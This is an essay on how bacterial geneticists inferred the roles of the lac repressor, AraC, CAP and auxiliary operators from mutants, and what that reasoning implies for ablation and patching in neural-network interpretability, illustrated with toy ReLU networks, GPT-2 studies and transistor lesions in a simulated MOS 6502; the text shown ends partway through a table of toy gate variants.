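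The 1966 experiment showed that the product of *i* binds the inducer, but not that it binds the operator. In 1967 Gilbert and Müller-Hill mixed radioactive repressor with DNA and spun it in a centrifuge. The repressor sank with DNA carrying a normal *lac* operator, but not with DNA carrying an oᶜ operator, or with normal operator DNA when IPTG was present. This confirmed that the repressor acts directly on the operator rather than by destroying an internal inducer, and that it can recognise the operator as DNA, without any messenger.

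Later experiments measured how tightly the repressor binds the operator and how much DNA it covers. According to Lewis, half the operators are occupied at a repressor concentration of about 10⁻¹³ moles per litre in a low-salt solution. IPTG raises that concentration to about 10⁻¹⁰, so the repressor binds 1,000 times more weakly. *The nucleotide sequence of the lac operator* (1973) reports that the repressor shields about 27 base pairs of DNA from an enzyme that digests the rest. All the oᶜ mutations then known lay within that stretch.

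### A gene whose loss leaves the switch off

Jacob and Monod suspected that cells control all their genes with repressors and operators, as Phillips, Belliveau and colleagues (2018) recount in *Figure 1 Theory Meets Figure 2 Experiments*. The best-known early exception was the genes that *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar arabinose. Ellis Englesberg and colleagues found that a regulatory gene, *araC*, controls several enzyme genes, much as *i* does in the lactose system, and that arabinose is the inducer.

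In 1965 Englesberg's group described 61 constitutive mutants of *araC*, called Cᶜ. A cell with both Cᶜ and the normal allele, C⁺, was inducible, so C⁺ was dominant. A geneticist used to the lactose system would have recognised this pattern and concluded that *araC* makes a repressor and that the Cᶜ mutants had lost it.

But Cᶜ mutants still make a working product. Cells that lack *araC* cannot switch on the arabinose genes. *An Analysis of “Revertants” of a Deletion Mutant in the C Gene* (Englesberg, Sheppard and colleagues, 1969) reports that arabinose raised the activity of the enzyme isomerase from 0.08 to 33.4 units in normal cells, but only from 0.10 to 0.17 in cells with *araC* deleted. Deleting *lacI* instead leaves the lactose genes on.

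| Test | *lacI* | *araC* |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutive allele beside a normal allele | Inducible | Inducible |
| Constitutive allele beside a null allele | Constitutive | Constitutive |
| Gene deleted | On without inducer | Off even with inducer |
| Stop triplet in the gene | On without inducer | Off even with inducer |
| Uninducible allele beside a normal allele | Uninducible | Inducible |

The first two rows are the same for both genes, but for different reasons. A cell with a constitutive *lacI* allele and a null allele has no working repressor. A cell with Cᶜ and the defective allele C⁻ has one working copy of *araC*, whose altered product turns the genes on without arabinose. Because C⁻ alone leaves the genes off, Englesberg's group described Cᶜ as dominant to C⁻. The constitutive mutants could not show whether the regulator was a repressor or an activator, because a mutation can cause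 constitutive expression either by destroying the regulator or by making it permanently active. The null mutants settled the question by showing what the system does without the regulator.

### The search for a hidden repressor

Supporters of negative control had a reply, which Englesberg and colleagues called internal induction. In this account, an undiscovered repressor, made by a gene called R, controls the arabinose genes, and *araC* makes an enzyme that converts arabinose into the true inducer. Without *araC* the cell could not make the inducer, so the repressor would keep the genes off. A Cᶜ mutation would alter the enzyme so that it made the inducer from some compound already in the cell. In both cases *araC* would look like an activator because its enzyme made the inducer that disabled the repressor, the same double negative that Monod had been slow to accept for lactose.

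If the reply was right and R existed, destroying R in a cell without *araC* should switch the arabinose genes on. To test this, Englesberg and colleagues took bacteria with *araC* deleted, treated independent cultures with a chemical that causes mutations, and spread them on plates where they could grow only by using arabinose. Colonies appeared after about six days, and the group studied 19, each from a different culture.

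None of the 19 mutants had the properties expected of a mutant in R. All kept the original deletion and had gained a second mutation very close to it. The group mapped ten of these mutations more finely and could place nine of them between *araC* and the enzyme genes. In the five strains tested, the new mutation affected only genes in cis. The colonies grew slowly, with isomerase at only 1.5 to 8.7 percent of the level in normal cells given arabinose. These results would be expected if the mutations had altered the site where the activator acts, so that the genes could be expressed weakly without it.

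Repressor mutants are fairly common in the lactose system, so their absence here was strong evidence against R. Englesberg and colleagues acknowledged that it did not rule R out. Cells might die without R, or they might have two copies of it, so destroying one would have no visible effect. Redundant components cause the same problem in trained neural networks.

The group also argued against two other explanations. The *araC* product could not be part of the isomerase itself, because cells still made plenty of active isomerase after a deletion removed *araC* and joined the isomerase gene to the controls for making leucine. The product also could not be part of the machinery that brings arabinose into the cell, because some mutants without it still accumulated the sugar.

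Experiments outside the cell then made the case for activation much stronger. In 1971 two groups reported making the arabinose enzymes from DNA in cell extracts, and the reaction needed both arabinose and the *araC* product, now called AraC. An extract contains many other proteins, so a defender of R could still have argued that the repressor was among them. Later work found a direct mechanism that doesn't require a hidden repressor. *Phage-assisted evolution of allosteric protein switches* describes how AraC, once it has bound arabinose, touches RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into messenger RNA, and holds it at the promoter.

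### What deleting araC concealed

A simple activator model could not explain why C⁺ is dominant over Cᶜ. It predicts that a cell with both alleles will be constitutive, because the Cᶜ product should turn the genes on whether or not C⁺ is there. Englesberg's group concluded that the normal product also represses the genes when arabinose is absent.

Evidence for this came from an unexpected side effect of the deletion. The group put an F factor carrying a normal *araC* gene and a defective isomerase gene into bacteria lacking *araC*, so any isomerase had to come from the chromosome. Without arabinose, isomerase activity rose from 0.1 to 3.4 units. When the *araC* on the F factor was defective, activity stayed at 0.1. Normal AraC could therefore activate the genes somewhat without arabinose, although normal cells hardly show it.

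They argued that the rise occurred because the deletion used to identify *araC* as an activator had also removed a nearby operator through which AraC represses the enzyme genes. Supplying C⁺ produced no such rise with a different deletion that ended inside *araC* and left this operator in place.

A null mutant shows whether a regulator's net effect is positive or negative under the conditions tested. Deleting *araC* revealed that AraC activates the enzyme genes, which need it for high expression, but hid the fact that AraC also represses them, because without the activator there was hardly any expression left to repress. Ablating a network component has the same limitation. If the behaviour disappears, the component was supporting it on those inputs but may also have been suppressing it on others.

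### Glucose and the activator of the lactose genes

The lactose system has its own activator. When *E. coli* has both glucose and lactose, it uses the glucose first, pauses, and then uses the lactose. According to *Diauxic Inhibition*, Monod discovered this two-phase growth in 1940, long before anyone could explain it.

The explanation involves cyclic AMP (cAMP), a small molecule that builds up in *E. coli* when glucose runs short. It binds a protein called CAP, which attaches beside the *lac* promoter and helps RNA polymerase bind there. The polymerase needs this help because the promoter is weak. ROTEL's *One promoter can be regulated by both activators and repressors* attributes the weakness to an imperfect match with the DNA sequences that the polymerase binds best.

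In 1968 two groups, one of them Ullmann and Monod, found that adding cAMP to the growth medium could completely reverse the effect of glucose on the lactose genes. *Mutants Missing a Factor Necessary for the Expression of Catabolite-Sensitive Operons* describes this result and promoter mutations that make the lactose genes insensitive to glucose. These mutations showed that the effect occurs at the promoter rather than at the operator or the repressor.

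The searches for constitutive mutants were poorly suited to finding CAP. They selected bacteria that made the lactose proteins when normal bacteria did not, but CAP is an activator, so losing it reduces production. A cell without CAP also has trouble using several other sugars, so it looks more like a generally sick cell than one with a defect in lactose control. In the diploid tests, the bacteria grew on glycerol, so the experimenters were not varying glucose, the condition that reveals CAP's role.

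A *lacI* null mutant makes beta-galactosidase without an inducer, but it makes less when growing on glucose because it still depends on CAP. In normal cells, the repressor limits how much CAP can activate the genes, so raising cAMP has little effect while the repressor is blocking them. An experimenter who varied only the inducer would discover the repressor, and one who varied only glucose in a fully induced culture would discover the activator, but neither would discover this interaction.

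### Two more operators

The oᶜ mutants revealed one operator, now called O1, next to the promoter. The repressor can also bind two other sequences in the lactose region. O2 lies inside the *z* gene, about 390 base pairs beyond O1, and O3 lies about 90 base pairs before O1, at the end of *lacI*. Amouyal (2014), in *From adjacent activation in Escherichia coli and DNA cyclization to eukaryotic enhancers*, recalls that in 1984 biologists still regarded both as evolutionary leftovers.

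In 1990 Stefan Oehler, Müller-Hill and colleagues destroyed the operators one at a time and in combination. Losing either O2 or O3 weakened repression only about two- to threefold, but losing both weakened it by a much larger factor, which Amouyal gives as 72. If the two operators contributed independently, their effects would multiply, and losing both would weaken repression no more than about ninefold. The combined loss has a larger effect because either operator can largely make up for the loss of the other.

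The lac repressor's four chains form two pairs, and each pair can bind an operator, so one repressor can hold O1 and a second operator at the same time while the DNA between them forms a loop. Binding the second operator keeps the repressor close to O1, where it can quickly bind again if it comes off. Either O2 or O3 can serve as the second operator, but on their own they hardly repress the genes.

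Single mutations were therefore unlikely to reveal them. A twofold or threefold rise in output that starts near zero is easy to miss in a search for bacteria that make the enzymes at a high rate. The two sites are also hard to damage without changing *z* or *lacI*. Amouyal adds that one researcher obtained genetic evidence that O2 contributed weakly, but another group could not reproduce the result and it went unpublished.

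Attempts to make the distant operators, O2 and O3, easier to study sometimes hid their effects. Many experimenters used strains that overproduce the repressor, reasoning that they could measure what a distant site does only if repressor was bound there. With so much repressor in the cell, O1 stayed occupied without help from a loop and separate repressors could fill the other sites, so the contribution of O2 and O3 almost disappeared. It became clear only when researchers worked close to the natural amounts, about ten repressors and one copy of the lactose region per cell.

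DNA looping also occurs in the arabinose system, where biologists first demonstrated it, as Schleif notes in *Regulation of the L-Arabinose Catabolic Operon araBAD*. Without arabinose, AraC holds two distant sites together and represses the enzyme genes. When arabinose is present, AraC releases the site farther from the genes, binds two neighbouring sites, and activates the genes.

### What survived

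Lewis judges that the 1961 model of gene regulation survives "essentially unchanged" in textbooks. The model was too narrow to be a general theory of gene control, but it describes a common arrangement. Phillips and colleagues examined 156 *E. coli* promoters recorded as having a single repressor site and no activator site. Nobody knows how *E. coli* regulates most of its genes, so it is uncertain how common the arrangement is.

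The lactose system does not quite fit the simple model. Oehler and colleagues had to remove O2 and O3 to get a version with one operator and no loops. Phillips and colleagues use this version to test whether they can predict gene expression from the number of repressors in a cell and how tightly the repressors bind.

Later experiments also supported Monod's idea that the repressor recognises the operator and the inducer separately. A protein-cutting enzyme splits the repressor into four small fragments that bind operator DNA and a large core that binds inducers. Jeffrey Miller and colleagues made more than 4,000 single amino acid changes to the repressor. Most changes in the first 60 or so amino acids, which bind DNA, destroyed its ability to repress, while the changes that produced iˢ repressors were scattered along the chain.

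## Applying the mutant test to a small network

An invented network with only four parts can reproduce the main *lac* mutants, and it is small enough to work through by hand. The signal *s* is 0 or 1 and stands for the inducer. A repressor *r* reads the signal, and two targets, *t*₁ and *t*₂, read the repressor:

*r* = ReLU(1 − *s*)

*t*₁ = ReLU(1 − *r*)

*t*₂ = ReLU(1 − *r*)

ReLU, a common non-linear function in neurons, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without the signal, *r* is 1 and cancels the constant 1 in each target, so both targets are 0. With the signal, *r* is 0 and both targets are 1. The targets stand for two enzyme genes on separate DNA molecules, each with its own operator.

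### The mutants as interventions

Zero ablation sets *r* to 0. Cutting the connection from *r* to *t*₁ makes *t*₁ receive 0, while *t*₂ still receives the true value of *r*. Clamping keeps *r* at 1 regardless of the signal. Each entry below lists *t*₁ and then *t*₂.

| Intervention | *s* = 0 | *s* = 1 | Genetic counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | Normal cell |
| Set *r* to 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | *lacI* null mutant (i⁻) |
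| Cut *r* → *t*₁ | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | *lacO*ᶜ beside the first gene only |
| Clamp *r* at 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | iˢ |
| Clamp *r* at 1 and cut *r* → *t*₁ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | iˢ, with *lacO*ᶜ beside the first gene only |

With *r* at zero, both targets stay on whether or not the signal is present, so all of the signal's influence on them passes through *r*. Cutting only the connection from *r* to *t*₁ would have the same effect on *t*₁, but *t*₂ would still respond to the signal. The second DNA molecule in a partial diploid distinguishes i⁻ from oᶜ in the same way. Cutting both connections would be equivalent to setting *r* to zero, because replacing a component's value is the same as replacing it along every outgoing connection, as Li and Janson (2024) note in the formal definitions of *Optimal ablation for interpretability*.

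Clamping *r* turns *t*₁ off, and cutting the connection turns it on. When the experimenter does both, *t*₁ is on, so *r* must act on *t*₁ through that connection. If *r* also reached *t*₁ by another route strong enough to switch it off, the clamp would keep *t*₁ at 0 despite the cut.

A real oᶜ mutation often weakens a connection rather than removing it. *Tight-binding repressors of the lac operon*, a 1979 paper, describes a way to select altered repressors that overcome oᶜ mutations. The method yielded 24 candidates. In the network, weakening the connection to a quarter of its strength gives *t*₁ = ReLU(1 − *r*/4). Without the signal, *r* is 1 and *t*₁ is 0.75, but *t*₁ falls to 0 if *r* rises to 4. An experimenter can also set a network connection to exactly zero, which gives a cleaner test than the geneticists had.

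In this network, *r* is subtracted from a constant. To see whether *r* could gate another signal, replace the constant with a variable *u*, so that each target is ReLU(*u* − *r*). When *u* and *r* are both restricted to 0 or 1, the target equals *u* if *r* is 0 and stays at 0 if *r* is 1, just like the gate *u*(1 − *r*). But when *u* is 3 and *r* is 1, the target is 2, while the gate would give 0. A subtraction followed by a ReLU can therefore match a gate over one range of inputs and differ from it over a wider one, so tests that only set *u* and *r* to 0 or 1 cannot distinguish the two.

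### A second copy of the repressor

Now give the network two identical repressors, *r*₁ and *r*₂, and a single target:

*t* = ReLU(1 − *r*₁ − *r*₂)

Setting *r*₁ to zero has no effect on the target. Without the signal, *r*₂ is still 1 and keeps the target off, and with the signal both repressors are already 0. The target stays on permanently only if both repressors are removed. Clamping *r*₁ at 1 keeps the target off permanently, even though *r*₂ responds normally. The network therefore reproduces the results of the dominance tests, in which loss of the repressor is recessive and the iˢ change is dominant.

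The mutation is recessive here because one working copy is enough to keep the target off. If each copy supplied only half the repression, so that *t* = ReLU(1 − *r*₁/2 − *r*₂/2), removing one would leave the target half on without the signal. In the original version, removing one copy raises the sum entering the ReLU from −1 to 0, but the ReLU outputs 0 in both cases. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a related problem. If a model's accuracy is already at the floor, ablating a head cannot lower it further, so a null result may reflect the measurement. The paper recommends a continuous measure that can still rise or fall.

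Geneticists knew that a partial diploid had a second *i* gene because they had put it there. When i⁻ had no visible effect beside i⁺, they called it recessive rather than concluding that *i* was irrelevant. A trained network may contain a second copy of *r*₁ that nobody put there on purpose, so a researcher who sets *r*₁ to zero and sees no change could easily overlook the copy and conclude that *r*₁ does nothing.

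A backup that becomes active only when the main unit is missing is even harder to find. Suppose *r*₂ = ReLU(1 − *s* − *r*₁). While *r*₁ works normally, *r*₂ is 0 with or without the signal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives a test for a pair of genes like this. The geneticist holds the backup inactive and varies the main gene, then holds the main gene inactive and varies the backup. The test works well for anyone who already suspects a particular backup. Otherwise, the number of combinations to test grows quickly. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that interpretability researchers often use, has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

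Patching can reveal some redundant copies that ablation misses. In the network with two identical repressors, the target is on when the signal is present. Copying the value of either *r*₁ or *r*₂ alone from a run without the signal into a run with it switches the target off, although ablating either repressor alone doesn't flip the output. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs networks with two or more carriers of a decision that behave this way when they are ablated by editing weights. These networks have no repair mechanism, although the combination of results looks like self-repair.

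*Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a component as necessary if removing it stops the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs with only that component active. Either of the identical repressors is sufficient to keep the target off, and neither is necessary. Patching does not help with the emergency backup, though, because its value is 0 in both runs, so copying it from one run to the other changes nothing.

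An important part can also look inert because its influences cancel out. The Stanford entry describes a cause that acts on its effect both directly and through an intermediate step, with equal and opposite strengths, so changing the cause doesn't change the effect. Holding the intermediate step fixed reveals the direct influence, and interpretability researchers can do much the same with path patching.

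### When zero is a convention

In the examples so far, a repressor at 0 was a repressor doing nothing. That was a choice of units. Here are two networks with one internal component, *h*, and one output, *y*:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Internal component | *h* = *s* − 1 | *h* = *s* |
| Output | *y* = ReLU(1 + *h*) | *y* = ReLU(*h*) |
| *y* when *s* = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *y* when *s* = 1 | 1 | 1 |
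| *y* with *h* set to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *y* with *h* set to its mean, half the inputs having *s* = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Networks A and B compute the same function, and in both, a higher *h* means a higher output. But setting *h* to zero leaves A always on and B always off. A researcher who treated this as a null mutation would call *h* a repressor in A and an activator in B. The same test distinguished *lacI* from *araC*, but here the result depends only on where a constant appears in the network.

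More generally, let *h* = *s* − *c* and *y* = ReLU(*h* + *c*) for any number *c*. The output still equals *s*, but zeroing *h* now fixes it at ReLU(*c*). With *c* = 3, the ablated output is 3, which the intact network never produces. In bacteria, the zero point isn't arbitrary, because a cell with no repressor molecules has zero of them in any units.

Mean ablation avoids this problem because the mean of *h* shifts with the constant. If a fraction *p* of the reference inputs have the signal, the ablated output is *p* in both networks. The output therefore depends on the choice of reference inputs, and it can be a value that the intact networks never give, such as nine-tenths on when *p* is 0.9. Resample ablation always gives a real state, on with probability *p* and off otherwise, but the average is still *p*.

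A and B do, however, respond the same way when *h* changes from one value it actually takes to another. Copying *h* from a run with the signal into a run without it raises the output from 0 to 1 in both networks, so a researcher can say that a higher *h* turns the output on. The researcher cannot say whether the network "without *h*" is on or off until someone specifies what replaces *h*.

### When zero means absence

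Zero is a reasonable stand-in for absence when the later parts of a network respond to it as they would to absence. In the four-part network, the repressor is already 0 whenever the signal is present, so setting it to 0 gives the targets an input they normally receive. They then respond as if the signal were present. Similarly, in bacteria, losing the repressor and inactivating it with an inducer both free the operator.

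Training can also give zero this meaning. Dropout is a training method that sets randomly chosen parts of a network to zero. Li and Janson point out that later computation then learns to treat zero as a sign that a part carries no information. But retraining a model with dropout produces a different model from the one the researcher set out to study. It also encourages redundancy, because the model must keep working when any part might be missing, so the retrained model may well contain several copies of *r* that the experimenter doesn't know about.

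*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) goes further in building ablation into its method. It divides a trained model's weights into components and estimates which of them matter on each input. Training then requires the model's output to stay about the same when the unimportant components are scaled down by any amount, in any combination. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the method draws some at random and searches for others that change the output most. This requirement is stricter than checking the output only when all the unimportant components are removed together. Two components whose effects cancel could pass that weaker test, even though removing either one alone would change the output.

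This is probably the best case for a real absence in a network, but it covers only components that are idle on the input in question. A component that the method classifies as fully necessary must stay fully on during training, so the training does not specify what the rest of the model should do without it. A null mutant is most informative about such parts.

### Deleting information and inserting it

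Li and Janson separate two ways in which replacing a component's output can do damage, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the current input. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of values that did not occur in training. In their example, a classifier depends entirely on one component to choose between two labels. If it lost the information, it should give each label a probability of one half. If it receives the component's value from an input with the other label, it gives the wrong label with full confidence, and the standard measure of error becomes infinite.

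The two identical repressors show the same difference. Suppose half the inputs have the signal, and we measure the average squared error after ablating only *r*₁. The intact network makes no errors, and *r*₂ can provide all the needed repression by itself.

| Replacement for *r*₁ | *t* when *s* = 0 | *t* when *s* = 1 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean (0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
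| Value from a random input | 0 | 0 or 1, equally often | 0.25 |
| Best constant (0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Resampling replaces *r*₁ with 1 half the time. When the signal is present, this corresponds to mutating i⁺ to iˢ, which is different from deleting the gene. Mean ablation has a weaker version of the same effect.

To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average over a chosen set of inputs. They find this constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it step by step. No replacement that ignores the current input can do better, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and its average error cannot be lower than that of the best constant in the mixture. In networks A and B the best constant would shift with *c*, so the method does not depend on which output value serves as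 the network's zero.

They tested the method on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". Damage means how far the model's predictions move from those of the intact model. For the median head or feed-forward layer, optimal ablation did 11.1 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 percent as much as resampling, and 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation. Optimal ablation by definition does no more damage than the others, but the gaps did not have to be this large. Most of the damage the older methods measured seems to have come from the inserted value.

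The choice of replacement can also change how well a circuit compares with others. Other researchers had worked out a circuit for this task by hand. When Li and Janson removed everything outside a circuit by optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29 percent lower error than the handmade one. With the other replacements they tried, even circuits smaller than the handmade one had 84 to 85 percent lower error. They take this as support for optimal ablation, reasoning that people who understood the model well had probably found the important parts. That is plausible, but whether the handmade circuit contains the important parts is some of what a test of it ought to establish.

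A related experiment looked for the layers that help a larger model, GPT-2-XL, recall facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Li and Janson obscured the subject of the sentence and then restored the output of a few layers at a time. The best window of five attention layers recovered 20.2 percent of the lost probability of the right answer when they obscured the subject with random noise, and 42.6 percent when they used an optimal constant. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 7.0 percent with noise and 1.7 percent with the constant. The constant thus showed more sharply where the model retrieves facts, although the model was unchanged.

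Optimal ablation is less useful for finding out whether a part raises or lowers the output. In the original network with one repressor, again with the signal present in half the inputs, the constant that minimises squared error is 0.5, which leaves the targets half on. A *lacI* null mutant shows the repressor's effect more clearly, because its genes are on. Optimal ablation hides the direction in which the output would move if the repressor disappeared, because it chooses the value that disturbs the output least.

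If none of the reference inputs contains the signal, *r* is always 1. Its mean and every resampled value are also 1, and a constant of 1 does no damage. All three methods therefore replace *r* with 1, which leaves the repressor active, so the ablation shows no effect. Zeroing *r* would switch the targets on. Geneticists found constitutive mutants under the same conditions, with no inducer.

Zero ablation gives the opposite error with a component that only supplies a constant. Let *k* be 2 on every input and let *y* = ReLU(*s* − 2 + *k*). The output equals *s*, and *k* carries no information, but zeroing *k* leaves the output permanently off. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) warn in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that removing a head from a transformer can shift the input to later neurons enough to "break" them, even if the head had no meaningful role. Although no single replacement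 value can distinguish *r* from *k*, varying the signal does, because only *r* changes with it.

### The conditions behind the genetic inference

The reasoning from *lac* mutants works when the genes are separable parts, a null mutation leaves the cell with none of the gene's working product, changing one gene leaves the others working as before, and the experimenter knows how many copies of each gene are present. In *What Is a Mechanism?*, Woodward (2002) connects conditions like these to a general account of causation, using the *lac* operon as one example.

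On Woodward's account, *X* causes *Y* if some intervention on *X* would change *Y*. An intervention is a change to *X* that can affect *Y* only by way of *X*. Turning a barometer's needle by hand does not bring on a storm, so the needle's position does not cause storms, even though falling pressure both moves the needle and brings storms. On this account, the inducer causes enzyme production even though it need not pass energy to the genes and works by disabling something that prevents production. Philosophers call this double prevention, and it is a problem for some theories of causation.

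Woodward also requires a mechanism to be modular, meaning that it must be possible in principle to change how one part behaves without changing the rules the other parts follow. Replacing i⁺ with a version that makes no repressor leaves the enzyme genes on, but they still work the same way. If the inducer acted directly on the enzyme genes, cells without a working *i* gene would still need an inducer to make the enzymes. They don't, which counts against that hypothesis. The same result would not count against the hypothesis that *i* makes an activator and the mutation locks it in its active form, as happens in the Cᶜ mutants of the arabinose system, so the argument also depends on knowing that i⁻ is a loss of function.

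Modularity is a strong argument for ablation. When a program overwrites one number in a running network, every weight stays the same. The Stanford entry describes an idealised intervention that replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value and leaves all the other equations alone, and ablation does exactly this. Bacterial genetics had no intervention this precise. The o⁰ mutations silenced neighbouring genes, and the deletion that identified *araC* as an activator also removed an operator. An interpretability researcher can also undo an ablation, run the same input again and read every intermediate value. Olsson and colleagues performed more than 50,000 head ablations, far more than anyone could have done with partial diploids.

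Some small research transformers have attention heads but no feed-forward layers, and in these the effect of removing a head can be stated exactly. Olsson and colleagues ablated heads in these models while keeping every head's attention pattern (how much it reads from each position) at its normal value. With the patterns frozen, each head acts linearly, and ablating one subtracts exactly the terms that contain it from the final scores, apart from the effect of the rescaling step. Feed-forward layers break this equality because they are non-linear.

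Interpretability researchers understandably rate these methods highly. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, calls patching and ablation the "gold standard" for finding where in a model a computation happens. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that head ablation is the strongest available method for establishing causal relationships, because if removing a head makes performance worse, the head must have been contributing causally. This is right about the head's actual output, even for the constant *k*, but it does not follow that the head was processing anything relevant to the task.

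The argument is therefore strongest on locality, provided the code removes what the experimenter thinks it removes. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* reports that the implementation matters. It also recommends comparing a head with random heads and with others in its layer, on data not used to select that head.

Real absence is harder to achieve, but a researcher can answer many questions without it by comparing two values that a component takes in normal use. Woodward allows a causal rule to fail under some interventions. His example is friction, which rises in proportion to the force pressing two surfaces together, but only up to a point. Similarly, the usual description of the later parts of a network may not hold when an ablation sets a component to a value far outside its normal range.

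In counterfactual ablation, the researcher replaces a component's output with its output from a real run on a neutral version of the same prompt, for example one with different names. This avoids confusing the model, but the replacement still depends on the original prompt and can leak information about it, as Li and Janson note. The method also fits poorly with a condition in the Stanford entry, that nothing behind the intervention should affect the outcome by another route, because the prompt both determines the replacement and affects the model's output through other components. On a single prompt the comparison is still fair, because the prompt is the same with and without the replacement. However, an average over many prompts does not show how the model performs when the component carries no information.

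Good engineering helps less with the remaining conditions. Researchers have to test in each network whether heads, neurons or something else are separable parts in the way genes are. They also have to find out how many copies of a part the network has, and a precise intervention doesn't help if they don't know where the other copies are.

### From causal relevance to causal role

Even a perfectly clean ablation does not show what the component does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe this as a gap between causal relevance, which an intervention can establish, and causal role.

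Olsson and colleagues found that ablating most of the heads outside the group they were studying raised the in-context learning score of small attention-only models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what comes next, and they scored it by how much better the model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. They suggest the score rose because many tokens are predictable both from general knowledge of language and from the earlier text. Damaging the model's general predictions therefore leaves more for the earlier text to contribute. If so, the ablation did not release in-context learning from control, even though the logic of constitutive mutants would classify those heads as its repressors.

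Hu and colleagues give a similar warning based on work in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden loss disturbs downstream circuits, so the immediate effect overstates what the region contributes. Ablation during a run is always sudden in this sense, which makes it less like a *lacI* knockout than the shared word "knockout" suggests. A *lacI* null strain has grown for generations without its repressor, whereas an ablated network's weights have not been adjusted to the loss.

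They also treat organisation, or how roles depend on one another, as a separate question, and their example resembles the problem of the second copy. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons on both sides of its motor cortex show preparatory activity. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to its normal course. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. It took both experiments to establish that either side could maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

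Hu and colleagues advise researchers to identify a component's role by stating the operation they think it performs, then choosing interventions for which rival accounts predict different results. For the repressor in the four-part network, one rival account resembles the inducer-destroying enzyme that the Paris group's first matings could not exclude. In this version, *r* has no direct connection to the targets. It suppresses an internal activator *q* = ReLU(1 − *r*), and each target copies *q*. As in the original network, zeroing *r* leaves both targets on, and clamping it at 1 leaves both off. But if the experimenter sets only the input from *r* to *t*₁ to zero in a run without the signal, *t*₁ switches on in the original network and stays off in the rival, which has no such connection. Biologists had to purify the repressor and mix it with operator DNA to settle whether it acted directly.

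## Ablation tests on systems whose wiring is known

Researchers can test ablation by using it on a system they already understand. If the experiments lead to a wrong account of that system, similar experiments on a language model deserve less trust. They have run such tests on a computer chip, on toy networks of a few parts, and on transformers built to run short programs.

### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

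Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, experimented on a simulation of the MOS 6502. This chip or a nearly identical one ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections of its 3,510 transistors, accurately enough for the simulation to run commercial games. Engineers understand the chip at every level. Transistors form logic gates, gates form units such as adders, and these units carry out the instructions that the chip reads from memory.

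Jonas and Kording damaged one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They counted a game as failing to start if the chip never drew its first frame.

| Games lost | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than 3,510.)

The chip has no transistors specialised for *Donkey Kong*, though someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some of the 186 are. Each one helps with a small operation, such as adding two binary digits, that any program can use. A transistor can matter to only one of the three games if only that game's start-up depends on the operation. With three other games, the list would probably be different. The damage did stop the game, so the causal finding is correct, but we learn very little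 from it about what the transistor does.

Other programs might still need the 1,565 transistors that had no effect, since the experiment covered only the start of three games. Jonas and Kording describe the damage as removing a transistor, but they forced each one permanently on. This is closer to a Cᶜ mutant, whose regulator is always active, than to a null mutant. A transistor that is normally on during start-up would show no effect, and forcing transistors off instead could produce a different list.

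Recording the transistors' activity was no more helpful. Some switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but the five examples Jonas and Kording present have no direct role in setting that brightness.

They suggest that lesions would be much more informative if the experimenter also controlled the code. If the chip performed the same arithmetic operation at every step, lesions would show which transistors that operation needs. A good hypothesis would also help, since someone who suspected that the chip contained adders could look for them.

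In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster agrees that lesioning the whole chip would not explain how it works, but replies that Jonas and Kording left out direct stimulation. An experimenter could set the voltages on one transistor and watch its output, then do the same with a handful of transistors to discover the logic gates. The experimenter could then set the state of a larger circuit, such as an adder, and work out its function from its outputs. This is a thought experiment, but it is convincing for a chip because setting inputs in combination can reveal what a single lesion cannot. The method requires knowing which transistors belong together, and Benster points out that nobody knows whether the brain has corresponding modules or what they are.

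### AND, OR and additive gates

Whether a single ablation has any effect depends on how the next component combines its inputs. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrated this with a one-layer transformer whose two attention heads each output 1. A feed-forward layer reads the sum of the two and outputs 1 if at least one head is on, which makes it an OR gate. (The target with two identical repressors, described earlier, does the opposite, since either repressor is enough to turn it off.)

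In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) built three versions of this toy transformer. In the table, *x* is the sum of the two heads' outputs, and an ablated head outputs 0. In the additive version, head 2 normally outputs 1.5 instead of 1.

| Head 1 | Head 2 | AND: ReLU(*x* − 1) | OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) | Additive: ReLU(*x*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
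| On | On | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| On | Off | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Off | On | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

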